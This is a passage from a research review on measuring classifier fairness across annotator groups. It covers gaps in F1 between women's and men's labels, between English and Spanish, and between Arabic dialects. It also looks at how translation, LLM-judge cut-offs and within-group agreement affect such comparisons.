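Preference training on each cluster alone took the fine-tuned models and trained them further on the tweets that divided the clusters. For each tweet, the method raises the probability of the cluster's own label, y, relative to the opposite label, ȳ. The loss that it minimises is

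$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{ref}(y)} - \log\frac{\pi(\bar{y})}{\pi_{ref}(\bar{y})}\right]\right)$$

Here π is the probability from the model in training, $\pi_{ref}$ is the probability from the fine-tuned model it started as, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly the method keeps the two models close. The loss falls as the model gives its cluster's label a higher probability, and it has no term for how often that label is YES.

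On the disputed tweets, the low-YES cluster's labels are mostly NO and the high-YES cluster's are mostly YES, so a model can do well in this training by giving nearly the same answer every time. After training, the low-YES cluster's model flagged 1.5% of tweets and the high-YES cluster's model flagged 95.3%. Always answering NO would have scored about 44 against the low-YES cluster's labels, and always answering YES about 42 against the high-YES cluster's, so the models' scores of 49.6 and 48.7 are only slightly better.

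The majority vote of the three models masked the damage, because the middle model decided whenever the two extreme models disagreed. The vote's accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 86.6%, while the gap between clusters nearly tripled.

Raising β from 0.1 to 0.5 reduced the share of tweets on which the three models disagreed from 94% to 73%. Adding preference examples from tweets on which the clusters agreed reduced that share to 35% and the gap to 11.0. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that a shared team signal keeps the models close to their clusters.

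The reward-based version doesn't fit that explanation. It samples several answers per tweet and gives each a reward of 0.83 for matching the model's own cluster, plus a team reward of 0.17 if the three models' vote matches the evaluators' majority. It then trains on the answers with a total reward of at least 0.5. Those are exactly the answers that match the cluster, so the team reward never affects which answers the method keeps. The models still didn't collapse into constant answers. A simpler explanation for all the stable versions is that they learned from both agreed and disputed tweets.

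The fall from 17.1 to 12.8 after mixed fine-tuning is uncertain because the high-YES cluster's score depends on only three people's labels. The rise to 35.6 is too large to dismiss for that reason. Preference training on each cluster alone also produced models that gave nearly the same answer every time in Spanish and with a second starting model, Qwen3-8B.

These clusters are probably easier to learn than demographic groups, because much of the difference between the clusters is in how often their annotators answer YES. A model can imitate that by flagging more or fewer tweets. In the EXIST data that Magnossão de Paula and colleagues used, women answered YES for 45.9% of tweets and men for 45.2%, so a model that learned only these rates could barely distinguish women's labels from men's.

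### Does training use a profile better than prompting does?

The evidence favours training over prompting for raising agreement. In Mohammadi and colleagues' experiment, describing a cluster in the prompt raised the average cluster F1 from 59.7 to 63.4, while mixed fine-tuning of the same model raised it to 79.7. Tan and colleagues gave their models profiles both before and after training, so the 17-point gain in accuracy came from the training.

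Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, tested whether giving a model an evaluator's demographics improves its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen positive text higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Adding the demographics to the prompt lowered AUC in five of six tests with models that had not been fine-tuned for the task. Adding them during fine-tuning worked better, though not for every model. It raised AUC by between 0.5 and 7.5 points in all four tests with small Qwen and Llama models, and by 0.15 and 2.4 points in the two tests with BERTweet, but lowered it slightly in both tests with ToxDect-RoBERTa. The sizes of the prompting and fine-tuning effects aren't comparable because the two sets of tests used different models.

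One of their results shows how F1 can mislead. Adding demographics to Llama 2's prompt raised its macro-F1 on hate speech from 39.4 to 62.1 but lowered its AUC from 73.0 to 70.8. The model had become slightly worse at ranking texts, so the higher F1 probably came from a change in how many texts it flagged. A researcher who saw only the F1 scores might think the model had learned to take the evaluator's perspective.

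Cai and Zafarani also checked whether trained models were using real links between evaluators' profiles and their labels. In a setting where demographics helped, the real profiles raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0, while profiles shuffled among the evaluators gave 64.5. In two other settings, the real profiles made no difference.

These results don't show that training reliably narrows gaps. Training with each group's labels can raise every group's score but leave the gap unchanged, or widen it sharply if the examples come only from disputed texts. Prompting has been less successful at both raising scores and narrowing gaps. However, the persona studies tested only models up to GPT-4.1 and open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and stronger models may follow profiles better. A direct test would prompt and train the same current model, then compare its F1 against women's labels with its F1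 against men's, using evaluators who were not included in the training.

Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, propose a way to train on group labels without a separate model for each group. All groups share one text encoder. Each evaluator group and each group that a post might target has a small output module, and the model adds the two relevant outputs to predict, for example, how Black evaluators would judge a post about women. Training on one group's label updates the shared encoder and the relevant modules but does not change the other groups' modules. Gupta and colleagues report better toxicity detection for individual groups and smaller disparities between them.

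A moderator still has to keep or remove each post for everyone. Gupta and colleagues therefore let the developer weight each group's prediction when combining them into one answer, for instance to favour the people a post targets. Combining the predictions brings back the trade-off of an ordinary classifier, but the developer now has to choose openly whose judgement counts for more.

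## What does a gap between languages measure?

An F1 gap between English and Spanish tweets measures the combined effect of all the differences between the two datasets. When women and men label the same tweets, only their labels differ, but a change of language usually also changes the texts, the evaluators, the share of positives and how well the model handles the language. A lower score in Spanish could mean that the model understands Spanish poorly, that its judgments of sexism are closer to those of the English evaluators, or that the Spanish tweets are harder to classify.

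### English and Spanish in EXIST

Mohammadi and colleagues ran the same experiments on EXIST's English and Spanish tweets with two starting models, GPT-4.1 mini and the open model Qwen3-8B. They scored the majority vote of three models against the majority label of the six evaluators. The table gives the English score minus the Spanish score, in points out of 100, for macro-F1 and for balanced accuracy.

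| | GPT, macro-F1 | GPT, balanced accuracy | Qwen, macro-F1 | Qwen, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | +7.3 | +0.9 | +3.9 | +2.8 |
| Mixed fine-tuning | +4.5 | +3.9 | +3.7 | +3.7 |
| Preference training on own cluster only | +0.3 | −0.5 | −2.4 | +0.5 |
| Reward-based training | +4.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Macro-F1 is 3.7 to 7.3 points lower for Spanish both before adaptation and after fine-tuning. After preference training on each cluster alone, the gap nearly disappears for GPT and reverses for Qwen.

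Mohammadi and colleagues do not attribute these gaps to language. They point out that the English and Spanish datasets share only 13 evaluators and also differ in their texts and class balance. In the test data, the majority label is YES for 39.3% of the English tweets and 58.2% of the Spanish ones.

Class balance probably explains most of the largest gap, because F1 depends on the share of tweets that are sexist as well as on the model's error rates. The published scores imply that the unadapted GPT model catches about 32% of the sexist tweets in English and 33% in Spanish, and wrongly flags about 1% of the other tweets in English and 4% in Spanish. Sexist tweets make up a larger share of the Spanish test set. If they made up the same share of the English test set and the model's English error rates stayed the same, its English macro-F1 would be about 57.8. Its actual Spanish score was 57.4,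 so the gap would shrink from 7.3 points to 0.4.

Which language scores higher also depends on the type of F1. On F1 for YES alone, Qwen scores higher in Spanish than in English at every stage, with a gap ranging from 1.7 points after fine-tuning to 7.6 points after preference training.

Even the 19-point difference in positive rates may have little to do with the two languages. Across all evaluators, the average YES rate is about 42% in English and 48% in Spanish. Much of the larger difference in the test data therefore probably comes from which six blocks of evaluators, with their tweets, ended up in each test set.

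The near-zero gap after preference training isn't good evidence of equal treatment. For GPT, the English score fell from 89.1 to 85.8 while the Spanish score rose from 84.6 to 85.5. For Qwen, English fell by 6.6 points and Spanish by 0.5, which put Spanish ahead. The same training also made two of the three models give nearly constant answers.

The English and Spanish scores also come from different tweets, so their sampling noise doesn't cancel as it does between women's and men's labels. With about 300 tweets per language, the standard error of the difference is roughly 3 to 4 points, before allowing for the small number of evaluators. By this estimate, none of the macro-F1 gaps in the table reaches two standard errors.

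### Designs that change fewer things at once

| Design | What stays the same | What still changes |
|---|---|---|
| Separate texts and evaluators for each language | At most the instructions and the source of the texts | Texts, evaluators, positive rate, the model's command of the language |
| Translated texts with the original labels | Labels, and content if the translation is faithful | Wording, translation errors, the model's command of the language |
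| Translated texts with new labels from native speakers | Content, if the translation is faithful | All of the above, plus the evaluators and what the content means to them |
| Texts in one language, evaluators from several countries | Texts and the model's answers | Evaluators |

The last design is the closest to comparing women with men, because any F1 gap must come from the labels. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (2023) applies it to English posts labelled by people from several countries. Labels matched more often between culturally close countries than between randomly formed groups, and less often between culturally distant countries. However, the design excludes people who don't read English, and it can't show how well a model handles other languages.

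### The same answers in 23 languages

In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) tested eight judges, models that grade other models' answers, on questions and answers that professionals had translated from English into 22 other languages. Grades for the same content differed between languages by up to about half a point on a five-point scale. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, and Italian, French and Spanish were near the bottom. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher grades.

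Researchers usually check such judges by pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the judge scores the better answer above the worse one. Zhou and colleagues describe it as above 90%, but the eight judges' averages range from about 80% to 91%. They then set a single cut-off for all languages so that a judge accepts half of the answers overall. Acceptance rates differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. Even among languages with pairwise accuracy above 95%, the difference reached 34 points.

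One judge correctly ranked 93% of the English safety pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian ones, but it accepted 23% of answers in English and 67% in Ukrainian. For the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?", it scored the better answer higher in both languages. The worse answer, which agreed with the question's premise, failed in English with a score of −4.51, but its Ukrainian translation passed with +3.57.

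These results are grades and acceptance rates, not F1 scores against human labels, but a classifier with a cut-off can have the same problem. Suppose a classifier flags 40 of 100 English posts, and 35 of those are among the 50 that humans labelled positive, for an F1 of 0.778. It ranks the Spanish translations in the same order but scores them all lower, so only the top 20 pass the cut-off. Of these, 19 are positive, for an F1 of 0.543. The gap of 0.235 comes entirely from the cut-off, and lowering the cut-off for Spanish would remove it.

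Subtracting a constant from each language's grades cut the gap in the judges' acceptance rates by 60.9% on average. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which presents translation systems for 1,600 languages, corrects a toxicity classifier similarly, by subtracting its average score on harmless sentences in each language. A constant can't correct a judge that treats particular texts differently in different languages. According to Zhou and colleagues, such differences account for 18.8% of the variance that remained after centring the grades.

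Separate cut-offs also require software that identifies the language. When Zhou and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, a standard tool classified 44% of the prompts as English. Applying the English cut-off to such prompts raised the acceptance rate from 50% to 75%.

### What gets lost in translation

A poor translation can create a language gap by itself. In *Unseen Harm*, Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) had each of five models label Urdu posts as hateful, offensive or normal, and then label its own English translations of them. Between 15.9% and 31.6% of the labels changed, depending on the model.

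They repeated the test with three of the models on 125 posts, using other translation systems. With Google Translate, 12.0% to 15.2% of the labels changed, compared with 19.2% to 24.8% with the open model NLLB-200. The Urdu posts and the classifiers were the same in both tests, so the difference must come from the translations.

Kara-Isitt and colleagues also report that models passed between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts in Urdu but flagged the same posts in English. They call this content "missed" in Urdu, which assumes the English answer is correct. But a clumsy translation can make a harmless post sound offensive, and the measure doesn't use human labels to check which answer was right.

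Even a good translation changes the wording, and a model's output depends on wording even within a single language. *Lost in Translation* (Kumar, 2026) measured a "noise floor", the gap that appears when the wording changes but the language does not. The study measures stereotyping rather than F1. Each of its 362 English items has a stereotyped and a counter-stereotyped continuation, and a score above 0.5 means the model gives the stereotyped one a higher probability. Kumar scored ten open models on the English items, on machine translations into seven languages, and on reworded English. Most of the rewordings came from translating the items into German, Finnish or Japanese and back.

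Rewording typically moved a model's average score up or down by about 0.008. The Spanish average was 0.007 below the English one, no more than rewording would produce. The French, Chinese and Arabic averages were 0.017 to 0.020 below English, which an item-by-item test found to be only marginally more than rewording could explain. The Korean, Swahili and Hindi averages were 0.026 to 0.030 below English, clearly more than rewording could explain.

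A model with a lower average score in one language may have different preferences in that language, not just weaker ones. An item's English score correlated at 0.48 with its score after rewording, but at 0.23 with its score after translation. Within Hindi, the scores of translated items correlated at 0.84 with those of their rewordings, so the Hindi scores were fairly reliable but followed a different pattern from the English ones. A classifier could similarly have equal F1 scores in two languages but make errors on different texts. A researcher with parallel texts can check this by counting the texts on which the classifier's answer changes between languages.

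Translation errors explain little of Kumar's result. Another language model judged 69% of the translations fully faithful, and the drop beyond rewording was 0.018 on those alone and 0.020 on all of them. Some errors were obvious, such as translating the name "Ebony" as the word for the wood. Kumar removed 37 translations in which the two continuations had become identical, mostly because the target language doesn't mark gender on pronouns.

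The same method would work for F1. A researcher can reword the English texts without changing their meaning, keep the labels, run the classifier again and record the change in F1 as a floor. If F1 on a translated set with the same labels differs from the English score by no more than this floor, language isn't needed to explain the gap. The floor should be measured on the same number of texts as the comparison. It would be too low for comparing EXIST's English and Spanish data, because rewording the tweets doesn't capture the effect of changing evaluators.

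### When the same content means something else

Keeping the original labels on a translated post assumes that the translation offends its readers as much as the original offended its own. *Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2024) tested this assumption with 300 memes in five languages. Native speakers corrected the translations, and at least five people from one country labelled each version.

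The majority label was hate speech for 51% of the memes in the United States and 63% in China. On average, two countries' labels matched on 74% of the memes, compared with 79% for randomly formed groups of evaluators. One meme joked about arriving in Cologne just in time for New Year. Only the German evaluators labelled it hate speech, probably because of the sexual assaults there on New Year's Eve 2015 and the dispute over refugees that followed, which even an accurate translation of the meme wouldn't explain.

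The United States and India disagreed most, matching on 67% of the memes. Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both countries to explain the disagreements. They classified 84.6% of the explanations as probably cultural (different social norms, for example) and 5.2% as language errors.

Because every meme exists in five languages, Bui and colleagues could change the language a model read while keeping the labels fixed. In 42 of 50 combinations of model, language and type of input, the model agreed most with the American labels. This suggests that a gap between languages can come partly from differences between evaluators, and that part would remain even if the model read every language equally well. However, all 50 results use the same human labels. The American evaluators also agreed with one another more than evaluators from any other country did, which probably makes their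 majority labels easier to predict.

### Three native speakers per dialect

Researchers can avoid translation by collecting texts that people wrote in each language, but then the content differs between languages. For *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) collected 6,731 YouTube comments in Saudi, Egyptian and Moroccan Arabic. Three native speakers of each dialect labelled all the comments in that dialect for sexism, and all the labellers used the same definition. They had to be citizens of the country whose dialect they labelled, and to have been born and be living there. An early pilot had checked only residence, and some of its participants gave very different labels from everyone else.

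| | Saudi | Egyptian | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments with a majority label of sexist | 42.7% | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Range of the three evaluators' YES rates | 36.7–49.2% | 32.4–36.2% | 33.2–55.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, macro-F1 | 0.782 | 0.737 | 0.837 |

GPT-5.6 Terra's score on Egyptian comments is 0.073 below the average of the other two dialects. Bazaid and Zubiaga checked whether a different mix of comments could explain this. They sorted the comments by how many of the three evaluators had called them sexist and measured each model's error rate at each level across all dialects. They then calculated the macro-F1 each dialect would have with those error rates. The mix of comments accounted for a gap of at most 0.027 for any model they tested. Differences in how far the comments depart from standard Arabic didn't explain most of the gap either.

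The remaining gap could come from the topics of the Egyptian comments, the model's command of Egyptian Arabic, or the judgement of the three Egyptian evaluators. Bazaid and Zubiaga say their design can't separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the evaluators.

Three people are too few to represent a dialect's speakers. The Moroccan evaluators' YES rates differ by up to 22 points, more than the largest difference between the dialects' majority rates, which is 15 points. GPT-5.6 Terra agreed with the Moroccan who said YES least often on 73% of the comments, and with the other two on 83% to 85%. Three other Moroccans might therefore have given the model a noticeably different score. The published confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty, because they are computed by resampling comments, not evaluators.

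Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have new Egyptian evaluators relabel a sample of the Egyptian comments, and to have speakers of the other two dialects label some comments from each dialect. A researcher could then change the evaluators while keeping the comments and the model's answers fixed, provided the evaluators understand the other dialects well enough.

### What non-parallel data can support

A researcher who has only separate texts and evaluators for each language can still rule out some explanations. Each language's positive rate and error rates show how much of the gap could come from class balance, as with GPT's 7.3 points. Comparing error rates on texts with similar levels of disagreement, as Bazaid and Zubiaga did, partly controls for difficulty.

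A researcher can also estimate a noise floor that includes differences between evaluators by repeatedly drawing two separate sets of six English blocks from EXIST and recording an unadapted model's F1 gap between them. The two sets in each draw have different tweets and evaluators but the same language. If the gap between the English and Spanish test sets is within the usual range of these gaps, language isn't needed to explain it.

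A researcher can also measure a gap within each language and compare the results. With EXIST, this could be women's F1 minus men's F1, calculated separately in English and Spanish. The subtraction removes anything that raises or lowers both genders' scores equally in one language, although the positive rates can still affect each gap.

In *Are Pretrained Multilingual Models Equally Fair Across Languages?*, Cabello Piqueras and Søgaard (2022) made a similar comparison with parallel sentences in four languages. They asked people to fill in a missing word, then checked how often a model's first guess matched an answer from each of four groups, defined by gender and whether the person was a native speaker. For the older model mBERT, the standard deviation of the match rate across groups was 0.3 points in English and 3.5 in German. They conclude that the models are not equally fair across languages.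 But each group gave only about 150 answers per language. With samples that small, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of around 2 points, so the German figure is weak evidence of a real difference.

The 13 people who labelled tweets in both of EXIST's languages provide a small check on why the positive rates differ. If they too said YES more often in Spanish, the Spanish tweets probably contained more sexism. If their rates were similar in both languages, the difference would more likely come from the other evaluators. With about 57 tweets per person in each language, only a fairly large difference would be clear.

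The unadapted GPT model's macro-F1 was 7.3 points lower on the Spanish test tweets than on the English ones, and different people labelled the two sets. Whatever its cause, the gap could be a useful warning to a moderator whose Spanish posts resemble the test tweets. But it doesn't show that the model understands Spanish less well or is less aligned with Spanish speakers. Researchers would need parallel texts with labels that hold in both languages to test the model's command of Spanish. To find out whose judgement it follows, they would need evaluators from both groups to label the same texts. The same caution applies to the TikTok audit that compared error rates on Vietnamese and English clips.

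## Does a smaller gap show better alignment with the evaluators?

A smaller gap shows that a classifier's F1 scores against two groups' labels have moved closer together. We can infer from this that the classifier is now equally well aligned with women and men only if each group's labels represent its members, the two groups are about equally easy to agree with, and the classifier responds to whatever they disagree about. That inference also assumes that equal agreement is the right aim, which many people dispute.

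### Do group labels represent the members?

Gender may be a poor guide to how a person labels. *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* describes a regression on individual EXIST labels that predicts whether someone says YES from their gender, age, ethnicity, education and region, with separate adjustments for each tweet and each evaluator. With only the demographic attributes, it gets 49% of the labels right, which is about chance. With the adjustments included, it gets 74% right, and gender makes no significant difference.

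The paper concludes that demographics account for about 8% of the variance in sexism labels, but the published figures don't support that number. On the regression's scale, the variance is 33.72 between tweets, 5.54 between evaluators and 0.30 between languages. A regression of this type also assigns a fixed variance of 3.29 to the randomness of single answers. The first three make up 92.3% of the total, and the paper attributes the remaining 8% to "demographic variables and residual error". The fixed 3.29 accounts for all of that 8%, so the calculation doesn't measure the effect of demographics. Differences between individual evaluators account for about 13% of the total, much less than the 79% from differences between tweets.

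Some demographic effects in the regression are large, but evaluators within one group can still differ widely. Black evaluators have 5.5 times the odds of saying YES compared with otherwise similar White evaluators, and people living in Africa have 0.06 times the odds compared with otherwise similar Europeans. Together, these estimates give a Black evaluator in Africa about 0.3 times the odds of a White evaluator in Europe, while a Black evaluator in Europe has 5.5 times those odds, so an F1 score against "Black evaluators" would average over both.

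The paper also reports that women's and men's majority labels match on 74% of tweets, and treats this as a sign of consistency. Chance could produce a similar figure. If someone randomly divided six evaluators into two groups of three, the groups' majority labels would always differ when the six split three to three, and would differ 40% of the time when they split four to two. Evaluators split three to three on about 12% of EXIST's training tweets. If they split four to two on another third, random groups would also match on about 74% of tweets.

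Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, compared what a model learns from a person's demographics with what it learns from a number that identifies the person. They trained Llama 3 8B to predict the rating that a particular person gave a text, using a collection of 147,648 ratings by 2,614 people. The ratings covered intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety and sentiment. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received either the person's age, gender, race and education, or an arbitrary identifying number, or both.

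When the model had seen a person's other ratings in training, the profile raised macro-F1 a little and the number raised it much more. Using both was no better than using the number alone. For people the model had never seen, neither helped noticeably. Most of the profile's benefit was for people whose combination of attributes was unique in the test data, and there was no consistent gain for people with common profiles, so the profile probably helped by identifying individuals.

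These results suggest that a group's F1 may not show how well a classifier agrees with the group's individual members. A classifier can match the women's majority labels well and still disagree with many women. Similarly, GPT-4's agreement with individual people in the chatbot-safety data varied about as much within groups as across the whole pool.

*When the Majority is Wrong* (Fleisig, Abebe and Klein, 2023) found profiles more informative when predicting individual ratings of offensiveness on a scale from 0 to 4. The average error was 0.88 with the text alone, 0.79 with demographics added and 0.92 with an identifying number for each person added instead. Adding both demographics and answers about people's experiences online cut the error to 0.69. Each person had rated only 20 texts, compared with an average of 56 in Orlikowski and colleagues' collection, which may be why the identifying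 number was less useful. But fewer than 9% of the full sets of answers belonged to more than one person, so these profiles could also have helped partly by identifying individuals.

### Small differences on contested texts

A group difference that explains almost none of the variance can still matter a lot for particular texts. Suppose women call 240 of 1,000 texts sexist, and men call 200 of those 240 sexist. Gender explains only about 0.2% of the variance in the labels. But a classifier that matches the men's labels exactly misses 40 of the 240 texts that women call sexist, or one in six.

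A regression can miss such disagreement. If only women said YES to 20 of the 40 disputed texts and only men said YES to the other 20, both groups would say YES equally often. The effect of gender in the EXIST regression would then be zero, because it measures only whether women say YES more often overall. To detect disagreement about which texts are sexist, the regression would have to let the effect of gender vary from text to text.

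Orlikowski and colleagues accept that their result may reflect small average effects rather than models being unable to learn them. They point out that Maarten Sap and others, who found effects of race on offensiveness ratings, had chosen texts about race and anti-Blackness rather than offensive texts in general. A researcher who suspects a similar effect for gender could compare F1 for women and men on texts about a topic such as harassment. Choosing texts by topic is better than choosing them by observed disagreement, because with three women and three men evaluating each tweet, many apparent disagreements between the genders are due to chance.

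### When one group is easier to agree with

Suppose members of group A predict one another's labels with an F1 of 0.85, and members of group B with an F1 of 0.70. A model scores 0.78 for A and 0.68 for B, a gap of 0.10 in A's favour. But relative to how well each group's members predict one another, the model does better for B, where it reaches 97% of the within-group F1, than for A, where it reaches 92%.

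The gap can be small even when a difference of this kind is large. In one version of the 100-text example, the men were unanimous on every text and the women split two to one on 30 of them. The classifier's F1 was 0.727 against the women's individual answers and 0.747 against the men's, a gap of 0.02. Pairs of women had an F1 of 0.79 with each other, and pairs of men had an F1 of 1. The classifier therefore reached 92% of the women's agreement with one another but only 75% of the men's.

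The original scores still matter alongside the adjusted ones, because they measure the performance that users get. For women that score is 0.727, whatever the reason for it. The adjusted score is more useful to a developer because it suggests how much room there is for improvement.

Pfohl and colleagues showed that even the best possible predictor may have unequal error rates, and they argue more generally against treating equal performance as a test of fairness. Equal scores can also come from a model that does less well than it could for the more predictable group. If the model above scored 0.70 for both A and B, there would be no gap, but the model would reach 100% of the within-group agreement for B and only 82% for A.

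Their results cover measures that average over cases, such as accuracy. F1 doesn't average over cases, but the argument about predictability still applies to it. Pfohl and colleagues also found that when two groups judge the same content differently, a model should predict better if it is told which group it is predicting for. That information still doesn't guarantee equal performance.

Their warning about unrepresentative data applies equally here. If the people in a dataset differ from the population it is meant to represent, a model can predict the recorded labels well and still be wrong about the population, and the data alone can't reveal the error. Recruiting equal numbers of women and men is fairly harmless, because a researcher can still score each gender separately. Removing people because of how they label is more dangerous. The chatbot-safety dataset DICES-350 began with 123 evaluators,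 and its makers filtered out 19 for low-quality work. If a filter like this removes people with unusual but sincere views, and removes more of them from one group, it changes that group's apparent opinion and its apparent agreement.

### Estimating the yardstick

A researcher can measure within-group agreement by leaving out one evaluator at a time:

1. Set aside one member of the group and find the majority label of the others on each text.
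2. Calculate the F1 of that person's answers against this majority.
3. Calculate the model's F1 against the same majority, on the same texts.
4. Repeat for every member, and average the people's scores and the model's scores separately.

The third step keeps the comparison fair, because a majority of fewer people is noisier. In EXIST, leaving out one of the three women leaves two, who have no majority when they disagree. Comparing individuals is simpler there, as in the 100-text example, by scoring each woman against each of the other two and the model against each of the three.

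When a person is compared with the majority of the other evaluators, that person's own vote must be left out of the majority. *TASTE* (2026), which presents a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, reports an accuracy of 0.741 for one of five raters against the majority of the other four. But its formula divides the size of the largest bloc by five, so each rater's own vote counts toward the majority it is compared with. The raters were unanimous in 17.3% of comparisons, split four to one in 36.1% and split three to two in 46.6%. From these shares, the accuracy against the other four alone would be about 0.60, if ties count as coin flips. The error is large because nearly half of the comparisons were three-to-two splits, in which one vote decides the majority.

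Models can exceed even a correct leave-one-out score. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) estimates a similar limit by repeatedly drawing single people's answers, and warns that models may exceed it. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) distinguishes the score of a typical rater from that of an ideal model that always predicts the population's underlying view. The ideal model scores higher because a person's answer also contains individual quirks. If any two people's ratings correlate at 0.3, one person correlates at about 0.41 with the average of three others, while the ideal model correlates at 0.75 with the same average. A model at 0.50 therefore scores above the typical person but far below the ideal model.

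Using the same labels to estimate the ceiling and to score the model is also a problem, because both then contain the same noise. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) avoids this by splitting each text's evaluators into two sets, one for each purpose. If a classifier beats the estimated ceiling by more than the confidence interval allows, the paper treats this as a warning that the ceiling may be too low, test labels may have leaked into training, or the ceiling and the score may have been calculated differently.

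Low agreement can come from careless labelling as well as from sincere differences of opinion, and dividing a model's score by it makes the model look better in either case. Prabhakaran and colleagues therefore divide agreement within a group by agreement between its members and outsiders, and call the result the group association index. A value of 1 means that people agree with outsiders as much as with their own group. If members of A and B predict one another across groups with an F1 of 0.68, the index is 1.25 for A but only 1.03 for B. B's members hardly share a view distinct from A's, so a score against B's labels is a poor measure of alignment with B as a group.

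### No gap, and no idea what divides the groups

A system can have an F1 gap of zero without capturing how the groups differ. In a hypothetical set of 200 texts, the women's and men's majorities both say YES to 60 and both say NO to 100. Only the women's majority says YES to another 20, and only the men's majority says YES to the remaining 20. Each of three systems predicts the women's and men's labels separately and is correct for both groups on the 160 texts where they agree.

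| System | F1, women | F1, men | Gap | Disputed texts with the right difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives both groups the same answers and flags half of each disputed set | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0 | 0 of 40 |
| Predicts each group correctly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
| Predicts men's labels for women and women's for men | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 of 40, all reversed |

The last system has the disagreement exactly backwards, yet it would pass any test that looked only at the gap.

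Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Fallback to Frontline*, devised a test that separates these cases. Let f(x, g) be the share of group g that would call text x toxic. For women w and men m, the true difference on a text and the model's predicted difference are

$$\Delta(x) = f(x, w) - f(x, m), \qquad \hat{\Delta}(x) = \hat{f}(x, w) - \hat{f}(x, m)$$

The test measures the correlation between the true and predicted differences across all texts, and the share of texts for which the model gets the direction of the difference right. A model that ignores the group will predict differences near zero, however accurately it estimates how offensive each text is overall.

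The study used 120 online comments, each labelled by about 55 women, 54 men and 15 non-binary people. Separate participants and 19 language models then estimated what percentage of each group would call a comment toxic. When people estimated their own group's view, the estimated differences between women and men had a correlation of 0.27 with the actual differences and were in the right direction 65% of the time. The best models did slightly better, with correlations of 0.34 for GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort and 0.31 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning, but no difference from the human result was statistically significant. People who estimated the other gender's view had a correlation of 0.35, so belonging to a group gave no visible advantage.

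The models did worse on the differences between men and non-binary people. The human correlation was 0.31, compared with 0.07 for Qwen3 32B with reasoning, 0.05 for DeepSeek-R1 32B, and 0.08 for GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort. At lower effort settings, GPT-5.1 did about as well as people. Poor overall accuracy probably doesn't explain the low correlations, because in a separate test on women's views, one estimate from a model was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own labels.

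Neither humans nor models predicted the differences between women and non-binary people. Amin and colleagues conclude that these two groups largely agree, because the measured differences had a standard deviation of only about 0.032. But with about 15 non-binary people per comment, chance alone should produce a standard deviation of roughly 0.1. The 0.032 may be a variance, in which case the standard deviation is 0.18 and the groups may disagree more than Amin and colleagues conclude. Noise in the human shares also lowers every correlation in the test, so the correlation of 0.3 may be a better result than it looks.

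The test suits systems that can answer differently for each group, such as the persona prompts that mostly failed to narrow gaps. An ordinary classifier gives the same answer for every group, so its predicted difference is always zero. A researcher can instead take the texts on which the groups' majorities differ and count how often the classifier matches each majority. A split of 20 to 20 would show that it doesn't match either group more often, but random answers on those texts would tend to produce the same split. The researcher would have to read the texts to tell whether the classifier agrees with women on one kind of sexism and with men on another.

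### Whose labels should count?

So far, equal agreement has been the aim and the only problem has been how to measure it. Gupta and colleagues treat the aim itself as a choice. Their model combines its separate predictions for each evaluator group a, on a post x about a target group t, with weights that add up to 1:

$$p(x, t) = \sum_a \pi(a, t)\, p_a(x, t)$$

Here $p_a$ is the predicted probability that a member of group a would call the post toxic, and π(a, t) is the weight on that prediction. Suppose the cut-off for removing a post is 0.50, and the model predicts 0.60 for women and 0.30 for men on a post about women. Equal weights give 0.45, so the post stays up. Putting three quarters of the weight on the prediction for women gives 0.525, so the post comes down.

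The case for equal weight is that everyone has to live with the same decision and no group has been shown to have the right answer. Equal weight also keeps the group with the most evaluators from deciding the outcome alone. Fleisig and colleagues cite evidence that majority labels reflect White evaluators' opinions more than Black evaluators', because Black people are a small minority in typical evaluator pools.

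Weighting groups equally gives people unequal influence when the groups differ in size. If four racial groups each get a quarter of the total weight, a member of the smallest group has the most influence. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal F1. With three age bands, they would tend to favour a band whose views usually fall between those of the other two.

Fleisig and colleagues argue for giving more weight to the people a text targets because they would suffer most from a harmful post and probably have the most relevant experience for recognising one. By this reasoning, a sexism classifier that reproduced women's labels exactly would be a success despite the earlier gap of 0.176, and narrowing that gap would make it worse.

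Gupta and colleagues tested the extreme version, in which only the targeted group's prediction counts. On a hate-speech dataset with four racial groups, their model reached a macro-F1 of 0.65, compared with 0.55 and 0.49 for two older methods. The table compares their model's recall for each group with that of the better older method.

| | Asian | Black | Latinx | White | Largest minus smallest |
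|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older method | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| Gupta and colleagues' model | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.17 |

The gap narrowed because the lower scores rose most, and the higher scores didn't fall. But the experiment didn't include equal weights, so it can't show which weighting is better. When the software had to infer which group a post targeted, the recall gap grew to 0.20 and macro-F1 fell to 0.59.

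Applied consistently, the principle would seem to give men the deciding voice on posts that insult men. A supporter could reply that women have more experience of serious harassment, but that would justify giving women extra weight because of their experience, not because of who the post targets. Gupta and colleagues also warn that someone could use the same weights to favor already privileged viewpoints, so they want developers to disclose the weights.

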